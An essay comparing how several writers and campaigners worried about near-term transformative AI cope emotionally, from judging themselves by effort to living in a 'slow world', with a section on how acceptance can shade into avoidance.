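Some people who expect transformative AI within years have written about how they cope. Duncan Sabien, who thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child's twelfth birthday, advises readers in *A Way to Be Okay* to judge themselves by something that is up to them. He tells the schoolchildren he works with not to make their happiness depend on their parents admitting they were unfair, because a stubborn parent may never do so. Similarly, he defines success as having done his best rather than having saved the world. By his best he means what he can realistically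 manage, so he also lets himself relax.

In *A Defence of Slowness at the End of the World*, a blogger called Sarah describes living in two worlds, a fast one where everything may change within a few years and a slow one where there is plenty of time. She can bear the fast world for minutes or hours before her mind pulls back. She thinks people trying to reduce the danger should work in the fast world but live in the slow one. If a friend gets engaged, she wants to imagine the couple's decades together, because she thinks that is what being happy for them involves. She also expects the slow world to protect her from impulsive decisions she might regret.

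A mother who has collected her friends' reactions to AI risk tries not to think about it for too long. One of those friends compares it to crossing a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but now and then he looks down and feels overwhelming vertigo. The mother wants to understand the probabilities as concretely as she can, but worries that she would break if she thought too hard about losing her son. She reminds herself that her duty is to help improve the world, not to feel its sadness.

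Another writer, who expects radical change in roughly one to four years and thinks good and bad outcomes are equally likely, recommends whimsy. The writer says people should do whatever useful work they can without burning out, but also sing karaoke, take the trip they have been putting off and wear cat ears if they have always wanted to. The writer used to be strongly attached to saving and delayed gratification, but now thinks people with little time left should worry much less about both.

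The organiser at PauseAI US objects to panic for practical reasons. Protests start small and take years of cooperation, and frightened people tend to give up on them for a post or video that might go viral. The organiser thinks some of these people mistake constant urgency for seriousness, and wants campaigners to live good lives while contributing to a long effort.

| Approach | What it asks people to accept | What it asks them to keep doing |
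| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabien: judging oneself by effort | Success may be out of reach | Everything they realistically can, with time to rest |
| Sarah: living in the slow world | Some denial outside working hours | Friendships, ordinary pleasures and long-term hopes |
| The mother: knowing without dwelling | A serious danger they needn't constantly feel | Estimating the danger and helping to reduce it |
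| The advocate of whimsy | Life may be short | Useful work, and the fun they have been postponing |
| The PauseAI US organiser | One person can't fix the problem, and everyone's efforts may fail | Patient campaigning and a good life alongside it |

None of the five thinks people should live in constant alarm. They disagree most clearly about time. Sarah wants people to live as if they had decades, while the advocate of whimsy wants them to enjoy the next few years. As with saving, the better choice depends partly on how soon the upheaval comes. Sabien's advice depends least on timing, because a person can do their best whether they have three years or fifty.

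These accounts show what some people find bearable, not what works for most. People whose methods failed had less reason to write about them. One reader was still not okay after reading a similar essay. They envied their wife, who as far as they knew had never heard of the danger, and decided they had to leave the forum for good.

### When acceptance becomes avoidance

Acceptance and avoidance can look the same from outside, since a person who has accepted the danger and one who refuses to think about it may both spend Saturday in the garden. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* cautions that any coping strategy should keep people in touch with reality, even when reality is uncomfortable, which suggests one way to tell the two apart.

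Sarah calls her slow world a form of denial. But she knows what she expects to happen, and she wants people who work on AI risk to use that knowledge at work. She differs from the young people in Ojala's surveys who played down climate change and did less about it. Her approach would become avoidance if she refused to consider AI in a decision that depended on it, such as whether to start ten years of training.

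Sabien's spouse worried that his approach was self-deceptive, because people who redefine success whenever they can't get what they want may stop wanting it. The spouse had written about a man who can't marry the princess he loves and persuades himself that a rich brewer's widow is just as good. Sabien replied that he also rejects this kind of self-persuasion, and still wants humanity to survive even if he doubts that it will. He then conceded that part of his own account was wrong. He seems to conclude that people should keep caring about a good outcome even if they stop expecting one.

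Measuring success by effort carries a further risk, because people easily believe they have done their best. Someone who signs one petition and counts that as success may have avoided a more useful but awkward task, such as calling strangers. They could guard against this by asking a friend whether they could do more.

A belief that keeps someone calm can also mislead them. Another of the mother's friends expects transformative AI soon, thinks disaster is likely, and keeps going by telling herself "we will win". This may do no harm as a slogan, but it becomes avoidance if she stops preparing for failure or ignores evidence that her plan isn't working.

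The reader who left the forum may have been coping sensibly. If they had no plans to work on AI, years of further reading would have distressed them more and improved few of their decisions. They could still ask a friend to tell them about anything that affects their job or their vote.

Constant attention to AI can also be a form of avoidance. The PauseAI US organiser suspects that some activists cling to urgency because they are afraid to take in what might happen. Another writer in the compilation thinks that people often think intensely about AI to avoid emotional pain. Neither offers evidence of how common this is, but it may be true of anyone who, like bethhw, reads forecasts in every spare moment. If the reading hasn't changed a decision in months, it would probably be better to spend an evening editing for a campaign or going out with friends.
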